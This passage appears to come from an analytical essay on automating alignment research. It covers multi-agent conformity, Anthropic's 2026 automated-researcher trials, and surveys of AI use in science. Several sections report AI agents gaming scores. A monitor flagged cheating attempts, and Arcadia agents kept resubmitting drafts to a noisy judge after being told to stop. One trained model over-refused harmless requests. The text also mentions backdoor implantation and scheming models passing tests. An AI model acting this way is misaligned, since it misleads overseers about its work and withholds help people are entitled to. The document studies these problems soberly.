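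Models also propose similar ideas. Chen and colleagues compared ideas that two developers' models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, generated from the same earlier papers. The two models' ideas were more similar to each other than either model's were to the human idea. Anthropic also saw its research agents converge when it ran several in parallel.

### Debate and conformity

In multi-agent debate, models see each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, which might reveal what a vote misses. Debate improved accuracy in some early experiments, but *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites research in which it was no more accurate than independent answers combined in the same way. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from voting rather than arguing.

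Models also give in to majorities. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would often agree with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reviews research that found models do the same when the other agents unanimously give a wrong answer, especially if the models are uncertain. In the paper's own experiments, models that had yielded still internally represented the premise behind their original answer, but this information no longer reached the group. Recording every agent's answer before the discussion would preserve at least part of it.

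Following the majority helps when the majority is right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) distinguishes agents that switched to a better answer during a group task from those that switched to a worse one. A single switch to a worse answer could turn a group's gain from discussion into a loss.

These results apply to agents looking for a joint answer. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, each system has to defend its own side, which removes the problem of agents giving in. But their dissent is then assigned, and in Nemeth's experiments assigned dissent helped people less than sincere dissent did.

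### Laboratory meetings between agents

Some systems imitate a whole laboratory. In *The Virtual Lab*, an agent acting as principal investigator leads a critic agent and agents with different specialities, such as chemistry and computer science. They discuss the agenda in team meetings, which took five to ten minutes, and carry out tasks in individual meetings. A human researcher gives general feedback. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the system can also hold several meetings on the same question in parallel and merge the answers.

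The researchers asked the agents to design nanobodies, small proteins similar to antibodies, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents combined three existing programs into a design procedure and produced 92 candidates. More than 90% bound to the original virus in laboratory tests, and two showed promise against newer variants, according to IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*. John Pak, whose laboratory ran the tests, called the procedure "quite creative" but very reasonable (Biohub, *With no need for sleep or food*).

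This is good evidence that such a system can do useful research, but showing that the meetings were responsible would require giving the same task and computing time to one agent working alone. Pak's tests also served as a check, as Lean does in mathematics, and identified two good designs out of 92. A critic agent that uses the same model as the others may catch careless mistakes, but the measurements of correlated errors suggest that it will miss many of the deeper ones.

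### When less communication helps

Agents can share every result at once, unlike human laboratories, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a case in which this is not an advantage. In Zollman (2007), *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists choose between two methods without knowing at first that one is slightly better. In each round they use the method they currently think is better, observe their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs.

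Early bad luck can lead a group to abandon the better method. A method that works 55% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials. If everyone sees a few such runs, they may all give up the method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears only from two neighbours, the discouraging results spread slowly, and some scientists keep using the method long enough to find out that it is better. In these simulations, sparsely connected groups reached the truth more often but took longer.

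Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, each collects little data, or the two methods differ only slightly. Otherwise, new evidence soon corrects misleading early results, and full communication is faster and just as reliable. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that preserving variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a method that works.

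An experiment with people found a similar trade-off. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, reports that at least one group member found the best solution to a problem in 44.1% of trials when members worked alone, and in 33.3% when they constantly saw each other's solutions. But the average solution was worse when members worked alone.

Many alignment experiments can easily be repeated hundreds of times, so agents running them should usually share what they find. Restricting communication makes more sense when each run requires training a large model, or when the question is conceptual and one persuasive mistake could lead the agents to agree early.

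This would not help much, however, if the agents all started with the same ideas. Zollman's scientists differ in their initial beliefs, whereas copies of a model may all favour the same method. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that developers can create some variety by giving agents different assignments. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents could choose any topic in machine learning systems, their citation diversity was 3.0%, compared with 13.5% for human papers. It rose to 14.1% when each agent was given a different topic, and also letting the agents read each other's earlier proposals barely changed that figure. But the share of human ideas they matched rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%, compared with 13.6% for human papers, so reading more widely did not bring the agents much closer to the approaches people chose.

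## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Most of the tests described so far covered one part of research, such as interpreting data or proposing ideas, and used tasks from outside alignment. In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials in which agents did alignment research from the first idea to the final result. Both used outcome-gradable tasks, so a program could score every method the agents tried, and the agents could try hundreds and keep the best. This makes the trials a good test of the critic's fourth premise, that nothing else can supply what laboratory practices supply.

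### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the trial that Anthropic published in April. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. The models' task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Both models were small, so a training run took less than two hours.

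Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, shared findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions to a server any number of times. The server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

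The main result is that the agents achieved a higher PGR than the human researchers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the old ones. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked a combined 112 hours or so, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also saw their score on the test questions after every submission, so they could pick methods that happened to suit those questions. The 0.23 measures how far known methods get with a week of tuning, not what two people could have discovered in 800 hours.

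One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as a noisy measurement. It estimates how reliable the label is from clues such as the weak model's confidence, then combines the label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being better, the weak model prefers response B, and the weak model is right 60% of the time on similar examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

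(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the method leans towards A despite the label. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, estimates the reliability of the labels again, and repeats the process.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The researchers tested two of the methods on new datasets, adjusting settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much poorer for code.

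The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. But according to Wen and colleagues' technical report, the method tested was the Bayesian one, which had a PGR of 0.78. The report describes no production test of the method that reached a PGR of 0.97.

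The method plausibly failed because the researchers had Sonnet 4 choose between responses with a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, a strong model that gave A a 50% chance would leave the weak model's answer unchanged. Letting Sonnet 4 reason before it chose might have produced stronger preferences, but the researchers did not try this. One failure with one method is weak evidence that the agents' methods cannot work in production, but it fits Wen and colleagues' observation that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they had.

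### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the August trial, in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. (This is a different Chen from the one who compared human and AI research ideas.) For each kind of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could not train the model on its own answers or those of any larger model.

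Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The table gives the best score for each failure.

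| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
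| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acts covertly to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a held-out benchmark. The researchers then chose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

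This is much better evidence of transfer than the April trial provided, and using several benchmarks probably helped. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4% on three others. Three teams that each used one jailbreak benchmark found methods that, on average, barely changed results on the benchmarks they had not used.

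The methods also made the model worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following, but their tests could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

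### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt per idea

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and had already published on at least one of the ten failures. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the training runs, while the human participants were paid $150 an hour.

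Anthropic's summary of the August trial reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged across several runs, against 20% for the human ideas. But the 85% averages winning methods, each the best of many attempts, while the 20% averages single attempts. The agents' best method did 20% better than the top human proposal.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates its score. If 150 methods are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It does not explain the good results in the Petri conversations, which they did not use to choose the methods.

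The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. A human proposal that damaged the model's general abilities scored zero, whereas an agent whose method did the same could adjust it and try again. Being able to revise seems to have mattered a great deal. On deception, the agents took 9.7 hours to overtake the best human idea, so their early attempts were no better.

For deception, too, the person's and the agent's winning methods shared a central idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The person focused the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent added pairs of texts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, to teach the model to correct only the false one. The trial is therefore good evidence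 that agents can refine a method through many attempts, but weaker evidence that they have better initial ideas. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine those methods.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of the plan's central step, in which one generation of agents helps to align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align, one that had received some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the early Opus version scores 158.

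Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%.

In this experiment, however, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, whereas in the main trial Petri had been an independent test. The 65% is therefore more like a result on practice questions than a held-out result. Production training also has to prevent many problems that the researchers did not measure, so the small number of examples does not mean that most of Anthropic's training was unnecessary. The researchers also did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

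The experiment shows that a slightly weaker model can correct known bad behaviour in a stronger one. But the plan also requires evidence that the stronger model is not scheming, and a scheming model might behave well in these conversations.

### When variety helped

The trials seem to give conflicting results on whether agents need to explore many different ideas. In April, the researchers gave each of the nine agents a vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Another team of nine, with no assigned directions, soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This team's PGR was a little under 0.7, almost triple the human result, compared with 0.97 for the team with directions.

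In August, agents converged on similar methods without obvious harm. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one of two answers. Across the ten failures, idea diversity stayed level or fell slightly while the scores rose.

Starting from human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues started 30 teams of agents from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also compared teams that started with five different human ideas, one shared idea or none. They ran each arrangement seven times, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

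These results are compatible because the problems and conditions differed. In April, most published methods had a PGR of around 0.2, so nobody knew a good approach, and a team that settled early was likely to choose a mediocre one. In August, earlier research offered a workable approach to most of the failures, and the agents could make progress by improving it. This agrees with the simulations by Zollman and by Rosenstock and colleagues, in which keeping several options open helps mainly when the problem is hard.

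Another difference is how long the variety lasted. Chen and colleagues sorted the jailbreak methods into eight families and measured diversity by Shannon entropy in bits, which runs from 0 for a single family to 3 (log₂ 8) for equal use of all eight. Teams with five human ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when 92% of methods belong to one family. The agents could all see which methods had scored best, and they may have dropped their original ideas in favor of those. In April, the assigned directions kept the agents' approaches different. The August result shows that different starting points don't help much when agents soon give them up, but it doesn't show that lasting variety would be useless.

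Counting families also misses variety within a family, so a team can look uniform by this measure while trying many different things. Nearly all the sycophancy methods used the same basic technique, but 74% of them also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Agents used steering to produce better answers for the model to learn from.

Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. Agents within a team shared their findings, so the April experiment compared one team with another and did not provide nine independent results. In August, human starting ideas made no difference, but every team had read a survey of human research, so this result does not mean that human ideas are unimportant.

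Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety by approving a proposal only if an AI judge found it surprising. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In the Petri conversations, however, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking, but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Someone who looked only at the scores would have chosen the surprising method for sycophancy, even though the ordinary method did better there in the conversations.

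### Shared results and failed runs

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy with parts of the set-up removed to find out which ones mattered. Agents that could not see each other's results closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for the full set-up. Without internet access, a team with a literature survey closed 29.4%, and a team without one closed 20.7%.

This suggests that sharing results and reading earlier research both help, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these figures do. Cutting off the internet while keeping the survey seemed to raise the score from 23.3% to 29.4%. That apparent gain is about as large as the apparent loss from removing the forum, so neither is strong evidence of a real effect.

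The agents' exchanges also differed from a laboratory meeting. Dunbar's biologists questioned what a colleague's data meant, whereas the agents posted results and code for others to build on. Before a method ran, monitoring agents checked that it followed the rules and matched a description its author had written in advance, but they did not have to judge whether its reasoning was sound. The trials therefore provide some evidence about sharing information and almost none about dissent.

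In April, Wen and colleagues also compared ways for agents to share findings. Agents did best when they had a copy of every finding in their own files. Keyword search worked less well, perhaps because an agent has to know what to search for, while browsing can turn up useful findings it did not expect.

Wen and colleagues preferred agents to evolutionary search because agents can investigate why a method failed. An evolutionary search keeps the methods that score well and tries variations on them, without examining why the others failed. If a promising method fails because its training becomes unstable, the search program receives only a low score and may abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, find the cause, correct a setting and run the method again.

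Dunbar's biologists similarly suspected the procedure before giving up a hypothesis. But Wen and colleagues based their observation on notes made while developing the system and had not tested it at full scale. A surprisingly low score is also easy to notice. When Jan Betley asked a model trained on insecure code how aligned it was with human values, the answer had no bearing on the experiment he had planned. An agent trying to raise a score would have had little reason to ask the question or investigate the answer.

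### Can many cheap trials replace taste?

Like Leike, Anthropic suggests that the "sheer volume of ideas" may make up for a lack of research taste. Simple probability shows how this could work. Suppose a researcher with good taste has ideas that succeed 20% of the time and can try five of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Agents whose ideas succeed only 2% of the time but who can try 150 have a 95% chance, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95. (This assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic for copies of one model.)

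The April trial also gives a reason to distrust taste. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so filtering the ideas in advance would have discarded useful ones. Also, when Claude wrote a large set of specific ideas before the experiments began, many sounded principled but did not work, and the agents made much less progress than when they chose ideas as they went along. Wen and colleagues therefore question whether research needs taste, if taste just means choosing directions that turn out well, or whether diversity is enough.

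A defender of taste can reply that people had already exercised it before the agents started, by choosing the problems, models and datasets and deciding what would count as success. In August, they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the intended behaviour. Earlier researchers' choices had also shaped the literature the agents read. The trials show that agents can look for a method to solve a well-defined problem without human taste. They did not test whether agents can choose the problem, which Dunbar thought explained much of the success of the laboratories he studied.

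Substituting many trials for taste also depends on each trial being short. If each takes 30 minutes, a team could test more than a hundred methods in two days. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing one method could take many long runs. With only five attempts, agents whose ideas succeed 2% of the time would have about a 10% chance of finding one that works. Good judgement about what to try first would then be valuable again. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast which experiments will succeed, which would automate part of taste.

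More trials may also bring smaller benefits than the scores suggest. Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking for two failures and tested them with Petri, which rates behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe):

| | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | Middle-ranked method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

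Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved nearly all the improvement. The top method on deception scored far higher on the benchmark than the middle method but did no better in these conversations. With four methods per failure, the researchers could not tell whether the benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful, the small models could not become any safer, or progress was slow. In any of these cases, ten times as many trials might raise the score a good deal without making the model much safer.

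### When the score is misleading or missing

A large search is also good at finding ways to score well without doing the intended work. In April, agents did this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In August, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor would have missed cheating that left no trace in the agents' reasoning or actions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Anthropic does not assume that future models will do the same.

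A method can also earn a misleadingly high score without the agent cheating. In a separate experiment, twelve agents worked for a week on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the gap by the researchers' measure, but it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The agents ran the trials, but the researchers had to anticipate this problem. Their check on refusals ruled out that version and 68 others. The best version that passed all their checks closed 22%. Without the check on refusals, the selected model would have been less helpful, and the reported progress would have been more than twice as large.

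Runs outside Anthropic have had mixed results when there was no good score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes three runs with teams of four to six Claude agents. In one, the agents had to write an essay arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and an AI judge scored each draft. The researchers hoped that the agents would collect new evidence, but after about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed. The agents had found that the judge's scores varied, so they kept resubmitting similar drafts in the hope of a higher score. When the researchers asked them to do good research instead, they kept pursuing the score.

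During a rerun, one agent restarted without its earlier context and began collecting data from an online forum. It then lost first place in the ranking and went back to trying to raise its score. The same agent could do real research, so competition for a noisy score seems to have been part of the problem. The assignment may also have contributed, because it fixed the conclusion in advance and the agents may have inferred from this that one-sided work was acceptable.

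In another of Arcadia's runs, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Nearly every early attempt got full marks, so the score could not guide them. This led them to devise harder tests of their own, which they used to find a method that worked. Agents in a second run did much the same. So agents can sometimes recognise that a measure is inadequate and replace it. But this measure was obviously inadequate, and the task was clear because the backdoor would either survive or not.

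It is harder to check whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on such tasks, optimisation shifts an agent's mistakes towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, more trials would make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research.

Dissent is hardest to replace when the objection is to the measure itself. A reader who commented on Bowkis and colleagues' paper compared the situation with aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specifications required. In the reader's account, researchers from outside engineering had to point out that meeting the specification was the wrong test of safety, because pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing. More tests against the same specification would not have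 revealed the problem. This analogy is not evidence about AI agents.

Defenders of automation answer that the measures can improve. Carlsmith hopes automated empirical research will improve them, and Anthropic adds that better ways of learning from a weak teacher could be used to train agents to judge fuzzy tasks. If that works, scored research will gradually widen the range of problems on which many trials can replace taste and dissent. But methods developed on tasks with known answers would have to keep working on tasks without them, and the April trial's best method lost half its PGR just by moving from chat responses to code.

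Researchers could test part of this now by hiding the score. Agents would work on a problem such as weak-to-strong training without seeing any PGR, and reviewers would choose the best method from the agents' reports alone. The researchers would reveal the scores only after the reviewers had chosen. If the reviewers usually chose well, many trials would be useful even without a visible score. If they often chose methods that sounded convincing but scored badly, the agents' success in the two trials would be weak evidence of how well they would do on research that nobody can score.

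## What surveys and publication records show about research groups that use AI

Anthropic's trials measured what agents can achieve, not how they change the groups that use them. The critic's third premise, that automation removes a practice scientists rely on, could be true even if agents did excellent work. A researcher who asks a model about a puzzling result gets an answer, but no colleague hears about the result. Publication records, staff surveys and mathematicians' accounts give some idea of how research groups are changing, though they include no recordings of meetings like those Dunbar made.

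### AI use in 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, compared papers that use AI with papers that do not. An updated version, published in *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves, so the data contain little or no alignment research.

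To find the papers that use AI, they trained BERT, an early language model, on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers without seeing BERT's results. Measured against the experts' labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall R, the share of AI papers that the program flags:

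F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program with 87.5% precision and 87.5% recall would get the same score.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that places each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured, roughly, the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists used AI most on topics with plentiful data, and a topic's funding had almost no effect on how much they used it.

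The other main result is that papers citing the same earlier paper cited each other 22% less often when that earlier paper used AI. If ten papers cite the earlier one, for example, they form 45 pairs, and the measure is how many of those pairs include a citation from one paper to the other. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many papers cite a popular result with little reference to one another.

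Teams were smaller too, averaging 5.6 people for AI papers and 6.9 for the others. About two thirds of the difference came from having fewer junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project (1.99 per team instead of 2.89). A team of six has 15 pairs of people who might correct each other, compared with 21 in a team of seven.

### Other explanations for the differences

Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The gain in output, for example, could partly reflect how they classified scientists. They counted anyone who had published a paper that uses AI as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with ten papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user and one with fifty a 31% chance, even if AI had no effect on output. The advantage remained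 when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison does not necessarily remove this bias.

The narrower range of topics is hard to interpret for a similar reason. AI methods need data, so papers that use AI will cluster where data are plentiful, whether or not using AI led anyone to change topics. Their shared technical vocabulary may also place them closer together on the map. Computer analysis usually needs fewer people than bench work, which might explain the smaller teams.

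The links between papers may be missing because an AI paper often introduces a tool. An astronomer and a cell biologist who use the same image classifier will both cite it but have no reason to cite each other. This would fit the finding that papers citing AI work covered a slightly wider range of topics than papers citing other work. Hao and colleagues also suspect duplicated effort, because the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were 77% closer together than the closest pairs linked by a citation. But their sample had about ten times as many unlinked pairs, and the smallest distance in a larger sample tends to be smaller by chance.

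The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, describes the 22% as a fall in engagement between scientists. The figure is based on citations between papers, so it does not measure discussion within a laboratory.

Most of the data also predate language models. The most common methods included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which classify data but cannot discuss what a result means. The methods also included language models, and early results for the years since 2023 look similar. But BERT could detect AI use only when a title or abstract mentioned it, so a group that discusses its results with ChatGPT and publishes an ordinary chemistry paper would count as not using AI.

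James Evans, one of the same researchers, has since supervised a study that asked scientists about AI directly. Its title, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), states the main finding. The survey records impressions, but the researchers also ran experiments on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If the scientists are right, a model is a poor substitute for a sceptical colleague, who often helps most by suggesting that there is nothing to explain.

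### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Surveys at AI companies cover people more like those who would work with automated alignment researchers. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. According to *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), employees now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said they depended on their team 80% less than before, but called the remaining 20% crucial.

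The employee who sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude was also asking "way more questions" in total, so colleagues did not necessarily receive 80–90% fewer. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks fifty in total, with 80–90% going to Claude, still asks colleagues five to ten. About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their team had not changed. Others worked with Claude more than with any colleague. One interviewee disliked how often people responded to a question with "have you asked Claude?"

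A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Even if the junior staff are better off, the group can lose something, because a colleague who is asked a question also learns what someone is working on and may spot a problem that the question was not about. In the discovery Dunbar taped, the head of the laboratory could ask what the two types of cell had in common only because the researcher had described the puzzle in front of everyone.

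Employees also worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. One said that people who debug a hard problem themselves learn how the whole system works, and that this happens less when Claude goes straight to the fault. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and thought it took experience to see the danger. Some engineers deliberately practise without Claude to keep their skills, while others doubt they will need them again. Losing these skills would matter for alignment research, because the present plan is for people to review the agents' work for years, and today's junior staff will be the reviewers in 2030.

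The survey has clear weaknesses, since responses were not anonymous, people with strong opinions were probably more likely to take part, and nobody had measured collaboration before Claude was introduced. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the changes may have gone further since. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Fung, an engineering head at Anthropic, as saying that the team behind the coding agent Claude Code had begun to find work lonely because everyone spent so much time with their agents. Anthropic introduced hackathons and lunches where people program in pairs. Fung considers both a success and says she learns something every time she watches someone else work.

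*Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (Hale, 2026) describes the same shift among employees in general, not only those at AI companies.

### Where scientists use AI in forming ideas

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on an OpenAI plan for researchers. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, but 68% of the scientists had also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. Developing ideas with AI is more likely to compete with the discussions Dunbar recorded than using it to fix code.

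How the researchers used ChatGPT depended on the stage of their work. They often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were looking for a direction, but once they had a question, they usually asked it to refine or evaluate that question. They followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example by asking ChatGPT to check or revise something. They could have checked the other answers elsewhere or discarded them, so the lack of a follow-up doesn't show that they accepted an answer uncritically.

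许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese newspaper article on the study, that more than a quarter of the scientists had used AI to assess manuscripts. Because different models share many errors, this use of AI could weaken criticism between groups as well as within them. The scientific integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik fears that AI-generated ideas will concentrate research on the same popular topics. Liao considers the effect on ideas an open question, since nobody yet knows how many of ChatGPT's suggestions end up in papers. The scientists had all signed up for an AI plan, so they are probably keener on AI than most scientists. OpenAI used software to classify the messages without reading them, which protected privacy but meant that no person could check the labels.

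*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, is based on a survey of more than 600 scientists and an analysis of 15 million interactions with Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported gaining more insights from other fields, but also leaning towards safer questions. If both reports are accurate, AI may be exposing scientists to more ideas while making them less willing to try risky ones.

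The scientists in the survey had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses because physical experiments had not sped up as much as analysis. A biologist in this position has more reason than before to discuss with colleagues which experiment to run. Much alignment research runs entirely on computers, so slow physical experiments don't give its researchers the same reason to consult each other.

### Mathematicians on solving and understanding

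AI can already produce finished results in mathematics. On 11 September 2026, about a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

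The signatories argue that until now, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of progress in understanding, because such problems usually resisted solution until someone had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying the idea in talks and private discussions, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI supplies solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solution no longer indicates that anyone understands more. The signatories fear that mathematicians will no longer pass ideas on to each other in this way. They also point out that supervisors often choose problems mainly to develop a student's skills, and the student doesn't develop those skills if a model solves the problem.

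*수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) collects reactions from Korean mathematicians. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, worries that researchers will talk to machines instead of people and follow whatever direction the model suggests. Kwon adds that a student who asks a model about an exercise gets one solution when several exist, and so misses the chance to see the problem in different ways.

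Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him understand the topic when he was later taught it. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects to ranking understanding above solving problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both people who seek understanding in order to solve problems and people who solve problems in order to understand.

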